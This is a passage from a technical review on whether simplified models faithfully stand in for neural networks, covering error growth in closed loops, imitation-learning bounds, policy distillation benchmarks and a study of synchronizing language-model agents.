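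They prove that each weighted singular value is at most the classical one multiplied by the standard deviation of the attention writes in their most variable direction. The gain over the classical bound depends on the *effective rank*, which is the total variance of the writes divided by their variance in that most variable direction, or roughly the number of directions the writes use. In Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, the effective rank was 10.8 out of 4,096 dimensions.

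If the variance falls off as a power law and the model mixes the input directions in a typical way, the bound is multiplied by about the square root of the ratio of the effective rank to the number of dimensions. With the figures for Qwen, that factor is about 0.05. The benefit is smaller for the linear models that Dhor and Chen fitted, because they kept only the 64 leading directions of the attention writes to avoid overfitting. With 64 dimensions instead of 4,096, the factor is about 0.4.

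Dhor and Chen do not report the value of the bound for any network. They did measure how well the assumptions behind it hold, and the results are mixed:

- **The linear model is only approximate.** At the middle layers, the error in predicting the next layer's function values was 30% of the size of those values in GPT-2 small, 18% in Gemma-2-2B and 15% in Qwen. The bound compares the reduced linear model with the full linear model, so it doesn't include this error.
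- **The dynamics change from layer to layer.** The theorem uses the same A and B at every step. When the team fitted one model to all layers of GPT-2 small, the error on held-out data was 0.433, compared with 0.263 for separate models. The gap was smaller for Gemma and Qwen.
- **The system may not be stable.** The residual stream tends to grow with depth. When the team added the logarithm of its length to the list of functions, A had an eigenvalue above 1 in all three models. In Qwen it was 1.291, close to the measured growth of 1.326 per layer.
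- **The inputs depend on the state.** The attention heads compute their output partly from the residual stream they write to. Some directions of the attention write were almost a function of the state, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. Overall, however, the state explained only 8% to 22% of the variance.

The eigenvalue matches the measured growth, which is good evidence that the linear model captures something real, but an eigenvalue above 1 violates the theorem's requirement that A be stable. Dhor and Chen suggest multiplying A by a number small enough to make it stable, which weakens the bound. For Qwen, undoing a damping of 1/1.291 per layer would make the bound about 100 times weaker for an input 18 layers earlier.

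Because the inputs depend on the state, the problem from the worked example returns. If an error in the reduced model changes the state, the real attention heads would respond to the changed state, and the two models would no longer receive the same input. So when depth is treated as time, there is feedback even within a single pass. To see how much this matters, Dhor and Chen removed the part of the attention write that the state explains and refitted the models. The eigenvalues moved five to nine times as much as sampling error could account for. They call this the sharpest open modelling question in their framework.

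It is also unclear how readable the reduced model would be. In GPT-2 small, the team tested the linear model's modes, the patterns that A simply rescales from layer to layer, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing eight modes cut the difference between the two names' logits by 25%, while removing the eight directions along which the activations vary most cut it by 60%. The choice of modes also varied with the sample of text. Features from sparse autoencoders are easier to read, but when the team picked the most frequently active ones, the linear approximation was worse for them than for Dhor and Chen's own functions, with errors of 52% to 64%. When the team picked the features with the most variance, the approximation was better for them than for Dhor and Chen's functions. A test planned in advance required the autoencoder features to do worse in at least 80% of cases, and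 they did so in 49%.

The theorem doesn't cover text generation, because it applies to one position in the text and treats the contributions from all other positions as given. If the reduced model replaced the network at every position, its errors would change the attention writes that later positions receive and, through the sampled tokens, the text itself. Text that the model writes may also have a different covariance from the Wikipedia articles used for calibration. An attention write in a direction that was rare in those articles counts as a very large input, which makes the guarantee correspondingly weak. The gap is larger for an agent acting in the world, because the theorem doesn't include P.

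## How fast do one-step errors grow along a trajectory?

The simplest model of how errors build up in a loop is

e(t+1) = ρ e(t) + ε

Here e(t) is the gap between the two models' trajectories at step t, ε is the new error that the simplified model adds at every step, and ρ is the factor by which the loop multiplies the existing gap. In the discrete system from the first section, ρ is the closed-loop pole a − bK, and with b = 1 the new error equals the one-step error. If the gap starts at zero, then after T steps it is

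e(T) = ε (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(T−1)) = ε (ρ^T − 1) / (ρ − 1)

After 50 steps, the gap is:

| ρ | Same error at every step | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 ε | 2.3 ε |
| 1 | 50 ε | 7.1 ε |
| 1.1 | 1,164 ε | 256 ε |

(The last column gives the standard deviation of the gap when the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of ε.)

With ρ = 0.9, the gap never exceeds 10 ε, however long the loop runs. With ρ = 1.1, a one-step error of 0.001 becomes a gap of more than 1 within 50 steps. Random errors partly cancel, so they produce a smaller gap than a consistent bias does, but the gap still grows exponentially if ρ is above 1.

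In a real system, ρ varies from state to state. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) estimates it by replaying recorded actions with one action changed by about the policy's usual error, then fitting an exponential to the resulting gap between trajectories. This gives the growth rate without feedback, whereas measuring the closed-loop rate requires a trained policy.

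### Errors at untested states

The recursion treats ε as a constant, but a simplified model's error usually depends on the state. Take the plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 again, controlled by a network that has learned f(x) = −0.5x. Suppose the network holds the state at zero throughout the recording, and compare two simplified models:

g₁(x) = 0.01 − 0.5x

g₂(x) = 0.01 − 0.15x

g₁ and g₂ are both wrong by 0.01 on every recorded input. When g₁ runs in the loop, ρ is 0.7 and the state settles 0.033 from its target, as in the previous section. When g₂ runs in the loop, ρ is 1.05 and the state is 2.1 from its target after 50 steps. g₂ is less accurate farther from zero, so as the small bias moves the state away from zero, the error grows and moves the state farther.

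### Quadratic and linear growth

Research on imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an *expert*, has studied this problem since long before interpretability took it up. The early theory covers policies that choose from a list of actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road. The argument goes roughly as follows:

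1. Until the copy first picks a different action, both follow the same trajectory.
2. The chance that this happens within T steps is therefore at most T times ε.
3. After that, the copy may be anywhere. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T.

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = ε T²

For the decision tree that agreed with the driving network 99% of the time, this bound reaches its maximum after 100 frames, or ten seconds, and provides no guarantee beyond that.

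Quadratic growth can really happen. Imagine a model that writes alternating 0s and 1s by flipping the previous digit, and slips 1% of the time. Under teacher forcing it gets about one digit in 100 wrong. When it reads its own output, each slip puts all the following digits out of step until the next slip, and about 29 of the first 100 are wrong on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example with the same arithmetic. (The digits still alternate, so this is partly the timing problem that Bewley warns about.)

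The same paper shows that growth can be linear if one measures the error on the states the *copy* visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now replace the expert with the copy one step at a time. Each replacement changes the cost only if the two would act differently at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up the T replacements gives

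extra cost ≤ u T ε

The improvement depends on u, which is a small constant if the expert can steer back to the lane within a few frames. If one wrong action sends the car off a bridge, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

Ross and colleagues proposed the DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm to make the error small on the copy's own states. It runs the copy, records what the expert would have done in each state the copy reached, adds those answers to the training data, refits the copy and repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the copies is nearly as accurate on its own states as the best single model of its type is on all the collected data.

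That best single model may still be poor if it has to be simple. A tree too small to imitate the network on all these states will stay inaccurate however many rounds of DAgger someone runs. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss (roughly, one with a single bowl-shaped minimum), and Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, point out that the result doesn't hold for non-convex losses like theirs. But DAgger suits interpretability in one respect, because a network can easily be queried for its action in any state, while human experts tire of labelling states.

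### Sequences of tokens

A language model also chooses from a list, so its errors grow at most polynomially with length, and sometimes don't depend on length at all. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2024 theorem about models trained with *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the recorded token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log losses add up to the negative logarithm of that product. Minimising a teacher-forced loss therefore also fits the distribution over complete texts.

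Suppose the learner picks from N candidate models, one of which matches the network exactly, using n texts sampled from the network. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

The squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible texts, where p and q are the probabilities the two models give each text. With a million candidates, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.01, the unsquared distance is at most 0.061. The copy's average on any quality score between 0 and 1 is then at most 0.061 below the network's. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the texts.

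The theorem assumes that one candidate is exactly right, but simplified models are usually too small to match the network exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that minimising log loss can then select a model whose squared distance from the network is larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to T. In the worst case, every method that minimises a sum of per-token losses has this problem. Other methods can avoid the growth in principle, but the one Rohatgi and colleagues analyse is impractical to compute.

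*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives an example that explains the growth. Suppose one text in 100 has an unusual opening that affects all of its 100 tokens. Getting these texts wrong would spoil only 1% of the output. But the loss adds up over 100 tokens in each, so on average it counts as much as an error on one token in every text. Training may therefore produce a model that fits the rare texts but is less accurate on ordinary ones. Here the error comes from the choice of model during training, before the model reads any of its own output.

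The KL divergence between a network and a simplified model can be used to bound how much their behaviour differs, even if no candidate model is exact. If the test texts were sampled from the network, the KL between the two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the KLs at each token. If κ is the average KL per token and T is the number of tokens, Pinsker's inequality implies that the two models' average scores on any measure between 0 and 1 differ by at most √(κT/2). With κ = 0.0008, this bound is 0.2 for 100 tokens, but at 2,500 tokens it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. A KL measured on web text doesn't give this bound, because the network would have written different text. A later section covers measured failures in long generation.

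### Nearby trajectories that converge

The arguments above count exact matches or compare probabilities, and neither works for an expert that outputs a single steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets within 1/n of the expert after n samples but has zero chance of matching it exactly. ε is then 1 by the earlier definition, however close the copy is.

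For continuous actions, researchers instead make assumptions about the loop. A system is *incrementally stable* if two trajectories that start apart but receive the same inputs converge, and if a difference in inputs has only a limited, fading effect. In the exponential version, some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 satisfy

|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ C ρ^t |x(1) − x′(1)| + C × sum over k from 1 to t of ρ^(t−k) |u(k) − u′(k)|

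If the inputs differ by at most ε at every step and the starting states are the same, the gap never exceeds Cε/(1 − ρ). With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the bound is 10ε, as in the recursion. Chaotic systems don't have this property.

The copy's command is the network's command plus an error. If the network's loop is incrementally stable and the error stays small at the states the *copy* visits, the gap between their trajectories stays small too. But a recording gives the error only at states the network visited.

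Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the copy's own loop is incrementally stable, the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total recorded error, where L is the largest change in the copy's output per unit change in the state. This holds for costs that change by at most one unit per unit change in state or action, and the multiplier doesn't depend on the number of steps. However, a learner that doesn't know the plant may have no way to make sure that the copy's loop is stable.

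### Exponential growth in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues' main result is that a copy can fail badly even if the plant is incrementally stable, both on its own and with the expert in control. The plants and experts in their proof are also deterministic and smooth. The learner receives n recorded trajectories, doesn't know the plant, and can't experiment or ask the expert anything else.

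In these problems, some learning method can bring the recorded error down to the order of a small number ε. But for every method that returns a "simple" policy, there is at least one problem where the expected extra cost is at least a constant times

the smaller of 1.05^T ε and 1/(M L²)

L and M limit the slope and curvature of the copy. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

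The core of the proof is a pair of plants that look identical in the recording. With one choice of the paper's free parameter, they are:

Plant 1: p(t+1) = 1.4p + 0.6q + u and q(t+1) = −0.6p + 0.2q + v

Plant 2: p(t+1) = −0.9p + 0.6q + u and q(t+1) = 0.2q + v

The states are p and q, and the commands are u and v. Both plants are stable without control. Each plant has its own expert, but when p is zero both experts set u = −0.6q and v = 0. This keeps p at zero and shrinks q to a fifth of its size at each step, so the recordings contain no information about how either expert responds to p.

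A smooth copy that matches these commands behaves approximately like u = −0.6q + kp near zero, for some k that it has to guess. The terms in q cancel, which leaves:

- Plant 1: p(t+1) = (1.4 + k) p, which is stable only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4.
- Plant 2: p(t+1) = (k − 0.9) p, which is stable only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9.

No value of k works for both plants. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes p grow by 15% per step in either one. To start the growth, Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of starting states, where the experts follow a curved function that the copy can learn only approximately. An error there moves p slightly away from zero on the first step.

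The plant would have removed this error if the copy had done nothing, so the copy's own feedback causes the instability. In simulations of a system built this way, random commands eventually did better than any of the learned policies. A network trained by *behaviour cloning* (supervised learning on the expert's actions) got worse at controlling the system during training, even as its error on held-out recordings fell.

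A "simple" policy responds only to the current state, has a smooth average response, and adds only noise that doesn't depend on the state. The result holds for any learning algorithm that produces such a policy, including behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from recorded data. It doesn't cover decision trees, because their outputs jump, but this isn't evidence that trees are safe. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the plant may be unstable on its own and has enough state variables, the error can grow like 2^T for every learner, including those that use the whole history.

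These are worst-case results for carefully constructed systems, so they don't show how often copies fail in this way. They also depend on the learner having only the recordings. A researcher who can query the network could find k by changing p alone, as with the two steering rules in the section on identification.

### Better data and longer chunks

One remedy is to record more varied states. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that, for linear feedback, the error in the copy's gains is at most the root-mean-square recorded error divided by the smallest standard deviation of the expert's states in any direction. With a recorded error of 0.01, this bound is 0.1 if the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, and 10 if it is 0.001. In the pair of plants above, p doesn't vary at all, so there is no bound. For nonlinear systems, Simchowitz and colleagues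 prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread out enough and its closed loop is incrementally stable.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues get this variety by adding noise to the expert's commands (*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, 2025). The plant receives the noisy command, but the training data contain the command the expert intended, so the recordings show how the expert corrects small deviations. They keep some recordings without noise, because noise shifts the average trajectory in a nonlinear system.

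This noise is the excitation described in the section on identification, except that it doesn't have to move the state in every direction. Errors in the copy's commands can push the state only in directions where noise in the commands also pushes it, so the recording covers those directions. In simulations, the method did about as well as DAgger and similar methods on one robot and was more reliable on another.

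Their other remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. If the plant is incrementally stable on its own, the gap can shrink before the copy reacts again. For long enough chunks, the total squared error along the trajectory is at most a constant times the recorded error, and the constant doesn't depend on T. The chunks can be fairly short, but the policy must carry them out in full, so predicting eight actions and replanning after the first doesn't help.

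Chunking makes a copy drive better but seems a poor fit for interpretability. If a network responds to every frame, a model that uses only every eighth frame leaves out part of what it is supposed to explain. Noise injection changes only the data, so it doesn't have this drawback.

### Matching sensitivities as well as outputs

The simplified models g₁ and g₂ had equal errors at zero but different slopes, and the slopes determined their closed-loop behaviour. Pfrommer and colleagues turn this observation into a training method and a guarantee. They assume that the expert's loop is incrementally stable, at least for small perturbations. If the copy is close enough to the expert throughout a tube of radius r around the expert's trajectory, the copy's trajectory stays inside the tube.

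How accurate a copy must be depends on how strongly the loop reacts to perturbations. In the example with ρ = 0.7, a steady error of ε in the command moves the state by up to ε/0.3, so the copy has to stay within 0.3r of the network everywhere in the tube. A copy with a bias of 0.01 and a slope of −0.4 instead of −0.5 has an error of 0.01 + 0.1r at the edge of the tube, which is small enough if r is at least 0.05. For g₂, the error at the edge is 0.01 + 0.35r, which is larger than 0.3r for every r, so no tube meets the condition.

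A recording from the expert contains only the centre of the tube. To control the error nearby, Pfrommer and colleagues train the copy to match the expert's derivatives as well as its outputs. How many derivatives it needs depends on how quickly the loop's response vanishes as perturbations get smaller:

- If the response shrinks faster than the perturbation, a close enough match of the outputs is sufficient.
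- If it shrinks in proportion, as in any linear loop, the first derivatives need to match too.
- If it shrinks only like the square root, the guarantee also needs second derivatives.

These guarantees use the largest error along the trajectory, so a low average isn't enough.

The team tested the idea on an artificial system with an adjustable response. Each method's performance began to deteriorate near the point where the theory predicted it would stop working. They then copied neural-network policies for simulated walking robots. Behaviour cloning with first derivatives nearly matched or beat standard DAgger in every environment. Results were comparable when the team estimated derivatives from small changes in the input instead of calculating them exactly.

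However, the copies in the robot experiments had more neurons than the networks they imitated, with two hidden layers of 512 units instead of 256, so the results don't show that a much smaller model can match both outputs and derivatives. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that even full-sized language models agreed less in their responses to deleted text than in their predictions.

Derivative matching doesn't suit decision trees either, since a tree's output is constant between jumps, making its derivative there zero. The tube condition still applies, because it compares only outputs. If a tree's steering command jumps by 0.06 while the network's changes smoothly, the tree must be wrong by at least 0.03 on one side of the jump. In the loop with ρ = 0.7, the condition then can't guarantee a gap below 0.1. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies policies that round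 their actions in a similar way. It finds that stable dynamics limit the growth of rounding errors, but an expert whose commands change abruptly can still cause large losses.

### What a simplified policy has to satisfy

For a network with continuous actions, an engineer can first check the network's own loop by starting pairs of runs from slightly different positions and measuring how quickly they converge. This gives rough values for C and ρ. Suppose these are 2 and 0.9 for the driving network, and a gap of 0.2 is acceptable. The simplified model's command must then stay within 0.2 × (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.01 of the network's at every state within 0.2 of the trajectory. The engineer can query the network at those states without driving there, but can't check them all if there are many state variables, so in practice the result would be an estimate instead of a guarantee.

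If the network chooses from a list of actions, the engineer needs to know how often the simplified model disagrees with it on the simplified model's own trajectories, and how much extra loss one wrong choice causes if the network then takes over. They can estimate this loss by letting the simplified model make a mistake and then giving control back to the network. With 1% disagreement and an extra loss of 3 per mistake, the total extra loss over 1,000 steps is at most 30. The quadratic bound from recorded states would be 10,000, ten times the largest possible loss.

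A simplified model that fails these tests may still follow the network well, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Its errors might cancel, or the trajectory might never reach the part of the tube where the model is wrong. Finding out requires running the model in the loop, which covers only the starting states and disturbances tried.

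## What happens when a simplified policy replaces the network in its environment?

Researchers who simplify a trained agent's policy often run both an open-loop and a closed-loop test. They record the network acting in its environment and fit a tree, a set of rules or a linear formula to the recording, a process called *distillation*. In the open-loop test, they measure how closely the copy's actions match the network's. In the closed-loop test, they put the copy in control and measure its *return*, the total reward it earns over an episode. When a paper reports both results, readers can check whether the match predicted the return.

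An early method of this kind is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. It trains a decision tree with the DAgger procedure from the previous section, so the tree learns from states it reached itself. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. It identifies these states using *Q-values*, which estimate the total future reward from taking each action in a given state. This weighting makes sense if the goal is a good controller, but it is a drawback if the goal is an explanation, because the tree may match the network poorly in states where the choice of action has little effect on reward.

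### Action error and reward in nine control tasks

*ORCAID* gives the most detailed comparison. The team trained networks on nine simulated tasks with continuous actions, ranging from rocking a weak car out of a valley to making a two-legged robot run. They then distilled each network in four ways:

- ORCAID, their own method, divides the states into regions with slanted boundaries and fits a linear formula in each region.
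- A standard decision tree tests one variable at a time and gives a constant action at each leaf.
- Cubist also tests one variable at a time, but each of its rules ends in a linear formula.
- RuleFit uses a single linear formula for all states, with rules as extra terms.

Every method used rounds of DAgger, so the trees resemble VIPER's but without the Q-values, which these networks don't provide in the form VIPER needs. Each result is an average over nine runs, with reward measured over 1,000 episodes per model. The table gives the share of the network's reward that each copy kept, and then its mean squared action error in thousandths. Errors can only be compared within a row, because the tasks use different scales.

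| Task | ORCAID | Tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98%, 17 | 99%, 20 | 97%, 22 | 82%, 36 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 24 | 93%, 37 | 95%, 21 | 60%, 104 |
| Lunar Lander | 90%, 71 | 39%, 102 | 88%, 64 | 79%, 100 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84%, 15 | 85%, 7 | 82%, 8 | 78%, 13 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103%, 12 | 5%, 42 | 69%, 12 | 7%, 43 |
| Reacher | 80%, 3 | 56%, 7 | 81%, 2 | 42%, 8 |
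| Swimmer | 90%, 59 | 95%, 58 | 101%, 36 | 87%, 65 |
| Hopper | 89%, 51 | 17%, 56 | 86%, 46 | 85%, 77 |
| Half Cheetah | 78%, 51 | 47%, 72 | 85%, 42 | 46%, 81 |

Action error ranks the copies fairly well. Of the 54 pairs of copies that share a task, one is tied on error. In 45 of the other 53, the copy with the lower error also kept more of the reward. In seven of the eight exceptions, the rewards differ by six percentage points or less, which could easily be noise.

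The eighth exception is large. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the tree had a lower error than RuleFit (56 against 77) but kept 17% of the reward against RuleFit's 85%. Increasing the tree's maximum depth from 1 to 20 halved its error from 112 to 56, but only raised its share of the reward from 6% to 18%. One possible reason is that a tree's action jumps whenever the robot's state crosses from one leaf to the next, whereas most of RuleFit's formula changes smoothly.

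Action error also doesn't reliably predict how much reward a copy will lose. On the double pendulum, which balances a jointed pole on a cart, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error, but ORCAID earned 103% of the network's reward and Cubist earned 69%. The paper attributes the wide variation in Cubist's results to the pole's sensitivity to small deviations in the actions. Increasing the number of Cubist rules from 30 to 150 lowered the error from 16 to 11 but had no clear benefit, as the share of reward went from 59% to 57%.

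On the single inverted pendulum, a Cubist model with one rule, which is just a linear formula, kept 101% of the reward with an error of 17. A model with two rules had a lower error, 12, but kept only 63% of the reward. The reward returned to 98% only with ten rules, when the error was 7. A pole close to upright behaves almost linearly, so a formula like u = −Kx can balance it even if K differs somewhat from the network's. A second rule may fit the recording better but add a jump near the balance point.

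A simplified model's size doesn't determine whether it can replace the network either. The double-pendulum network has hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. ORCAID replaced it with a model of size 146, counting coefficients and conditions, while the tree had a size of more than 4,000 and kept 5% of the reward. The tree had been refitted on states from its own runs, so this refitting was not enough when the model had the wrong form.

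Removing DAgger from ORCAID on the pendulum task, one of the simpler tasks, did not change the share of reward at any depth tested. The share reached 92% at depth three. This may be because of how ORCAID collects its first round of data. It groups the states that the network visited, adds random noise to the centre of each group, and records the action the network would take at the resulting states. This serves much the same purpose as the noise injection described in the previous section.

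The table may make action error look more reliable than it is. The team used reward to choose the size of each model, and its DAgger loop stops when a new round lowers the reward. This removes some copies that had low action error but performed badly. Selecting models by action error alone could produce more cases like Hopper.

### Agreement on discrete actions

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) counted how often simplified copies chose the same action as the original network, for networks that pick from a list of actions. They trained networks on two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and on a version of Lunar Lander with four actions, using three common reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN). They then recorded 1,000 episodes of each and fitted three kinds of copies to all the recorded states.

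In the Atari copies, a convolutional network still turns the screen into 16 numbers, and the simplified policy replaces only the step from those numbers to an action. Decision trees using these numbers earned almost exactly the same return as the PPO and DQN networks in MsPacman. In RoadRunner, they earned 102.7% of the PPO network's return and 98.9% of the DQN network's.

A perfect match can mean little, as with the A2C networks for both games. The MsPacman network chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. A rule that always chooses this action agrees with the network 100% of the time and earns the same return, but neither result is a real test of the rule. Qian and colleagues rightly treat these cases as uninformative.

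Lunar Lander is more useful because the results vary. The figures below are each copy's return as a percentage of the original network's:

| Network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it treats the action numbers as quantities, predicts a number between them, and rounds. Action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the network uses the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the regression predicts 2 and fires the main engine, which the network never did there. According to Qian and colleagues, these errors accumulate over an episode until the lander crashes.

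The tree agreed with the DQN network in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, yet logistic regression's return was more than four times the tree's. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one.

That conclusion depends on what the copy is for. As a pilot, logistic regression is clearly better. But an explanation of the DQN network should earn about what the network earns, and logistic regression earned nearly twice as much. Its return is 98 percentage points away from the original's, while the tree's is 54 points away. By this standard the tree is the better copy, and the agreement score ranked the two correctly. (The percentages also exaggerate the differences if the original return is small, and the paper describes this network as one of the weaker ones.)

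An earlier version of the same line of work found bigger gaps. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER, a 2025 method that explains a policy through *Shapley values*. These divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The extended method works as follows:

1. For each recorded state, compute how much each of the 16 features contributed to the network's choice.
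2. Sort these lists of contributions into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a state about equally far from both centres.
4. Ask the network which action it would take in each of these states, and fit the copy to the answers.

MsPacman has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the copies for that game learned from only 36 states. RoadRunner has 18 actions, so its copies learned from 153. These states were chosen to lie on the boundaries between actions, and they may not be the ones that matter most during play.

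In MsPacman, a logistic regression copy of the PPO network agreed with it in 82.9% of states but earned a low return. In RoadRunner, a tree agreed with the DQN network in only 54.7% of states but slightly outperformed it. Qian and Zhao infer that agreement measures alignment with the network rather than success at the task.

The RoadRunner tree chose a different action from the network almost half the time, so its low agreement correctly indicated that it described the network badly, regardless of its score in the game. Output matching failed for the MsPacman copy, whose average agreement of 82.9% made it look like a good account of the network even though it played quite differently. That average doesn't show whether the disagreements happen in quiet corridors or next to a ghost.

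### When the copy does better than the network

A copy can outperform the network it imitates because it leaves out some of the network's mistakes. ORCAID describes an experiment that uses a copy to look for such mistakes. On Swimmer, a simulated chain of three links, one copy divided all states into two regions, with a linear formula for each. The team mirrored a region by reversing the sign of one variable, such as the angle of the second joint, in the condition that defines the region. They then let the network control the swimmer everywhere except in the mirrored region, where they used the copy's formula instead.

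If the return goes up, the network was making poor choices in the mirrored region, perhaps because it never learned that the swimmer is symmetrical. The team tried many such changes and compared returns over hundreds of episodes, using a statistical test that corrects for the number of attempts. They found improvements of up to 4.2% on Swimmer, in 61% of trials. They found none on Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target.

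Here the simplified model led to a specific claim about the network, and the test kept the network in the loop. That test is more relevant to explaining the network than the simplified model's own return. But a better return doesn't establish that the network divides states as the simplified model does, because a formula can improve a bad decision without describing how the network made it.

### Four tests for a population of language models

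Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, went further in separating the open-loop tests from the closed-loop one. They placed 17 language-model agents on a circle. At each step, every agent reads where the others are relative to itself and chooses to advance, stay or move back. All the agents then move at once:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ω + K f(t)

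Here x is the agent's angle and ω is a small drift that differs between agents. The choice f is 1, 0 or −1, and K sets how far it moves the agent. Nobody tells the agents to gather. To measure whether they do, the team draws an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the circle to each agent and averages the arrows. The length of the average arrow, called the *alignment*, is 1 if all the agents are at the same point and close to 0 if they are spread evenly.

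The team described the same agents' positions in three ways. One used six numbers to summarise the broad pattern. The other two listed the share of agents in each of 24 segments of the circle, one labelling each segment by its centre and the other by its two ends. The team ran each version for 100 steps from six sets of starting positions.

With K = 0.15, the agents' alignment depended on which description they were given. Agents based on GPT-5.4 mini reached an average alignment of 0.996 when given the summary, 0.727 with the list of centres and 0.507 with the list of intervals. Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reached at least 0.9 in all six runs with either list, but in none with the summary. When K was 0, the agents' choices had no effect on their positions, so the loop was open and all three descriptions gave identical trajectories.

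#### An explanation from fixed inputs

A natural explanation is that agents gather if they tend to move towards the others. The team measured this tendency in open loop by placing the other agents in a single cluster and rotating it around one agent. They recorded that agent's average choice at 36 angles and fitted a sum of sine and cosine waves to these averages. A positive coefficient on the first sine wave means the agent tends to advance when the cluster is ahead and move back when it is behind.

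For Claude, this coefficient was between 1.23 and 1.28 with the two lists, and those populations gathered. It was also clearly positive with the summary, between 0.94 and 1.03, but that population didn't gather at K = 0.15. The explanation correctly describes the measured responses but incorrectly predicts the closed-loop behaviour.

The response to the summary was also shifted by about 37° when the cluster was narrow. Ezaki and colleagues think this shift might be what prevents alignment, but they haven't tested this idea. A running population often forms more than one cluster, so a curve measured with a single cluster may not apply.

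#### The four levels

A single run takes 1,700 calls to a language model, so the team also tried to replace GPT with a small statistical model. It receives numbers that describe the arrangement of the other agents, 15 for the summary and 39 for each list, and predicts the probability of each choice. The team fitted a separate model for each description and evaluated the models at four levels:

1. **Reproducibility.** Does a model fitted to one batch of GPT's answers also predict a second batch of answers to the same inputs?
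2. **Unseen controlled inputs.** Does it predict answers to artificial arrangements that were left out of the fitting? It has to beat a baseline that knows only how many other agents there are.
3. **Coverage of the loop's states.** Do the arrangements that arise in real populations resemble those used for fitting, and did GPT respond consistently to similar arrangements?
4. **Prospective accuracy.** If the model runs a population from the same starting positions as GPT, does the population end up in the same condition?

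A model that failed one level didn't go on to the next. The results were:

| Level | Summary | Centres | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproducibility | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| 2. Unseen controlled inputs | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| 3. Coverage of the loop's states | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| 4. Prospective accuracy | Improved after a revision, but not on every measure | Not run | Not run |

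The first two levels are careful versions of output matching, and they didn't distinguish between the three models. The third level did, and the two failures had different causes.

For centres, the team checked 36 arrangements like those in running populations, and none had adequate support in the data. The controlled inputs included similar arrangements, but GPT had usually moved in those, whereas it mostly stayed put in the new ones. The two tests also ranked the models differently. With 16 other agents, the baseline that ignores their positions was the worst model on the controlled inputs and the best on the new arrangements.

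For intervals, all 1,512 arrangements had an exact match in the data by the team's measure, but GPT's answers to the closest matches often disagreed with one another. Among the 1,430 arrangements with 16 other agents, 64.4% had conflicting answers, another 30.3% had the same problem as centres, and only 5.3% had adequate support. Ezaki and colleagues don't know why the answers varied. The numbers given to the model may leave out something GPT responds to, each estimate may rest on too few answers, or OpenAI may have changed GPT between batches.

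For the driving network, the third level would mean checking whether frames from real drives resemble the frames used to test the tree. This requires a log of real drives, but the tree doesn't have to drive. The third level can still miss problems that the simplified model itself causes. Ezaki and colleagues checked states from populations run by GPT, but a simplified model with small errors may steer the population into states that GPT never produces. Only the fourth level can reveal this.

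#### The model that reached the loop

The simplified model seemed accurate on controlled inputs, but the team found an error when they compared it with GPT on arrangements taken from real populations. In some of these arrangements, GPT never stayed put, while the model assigned staying a probability of roughly 4% to 24%.

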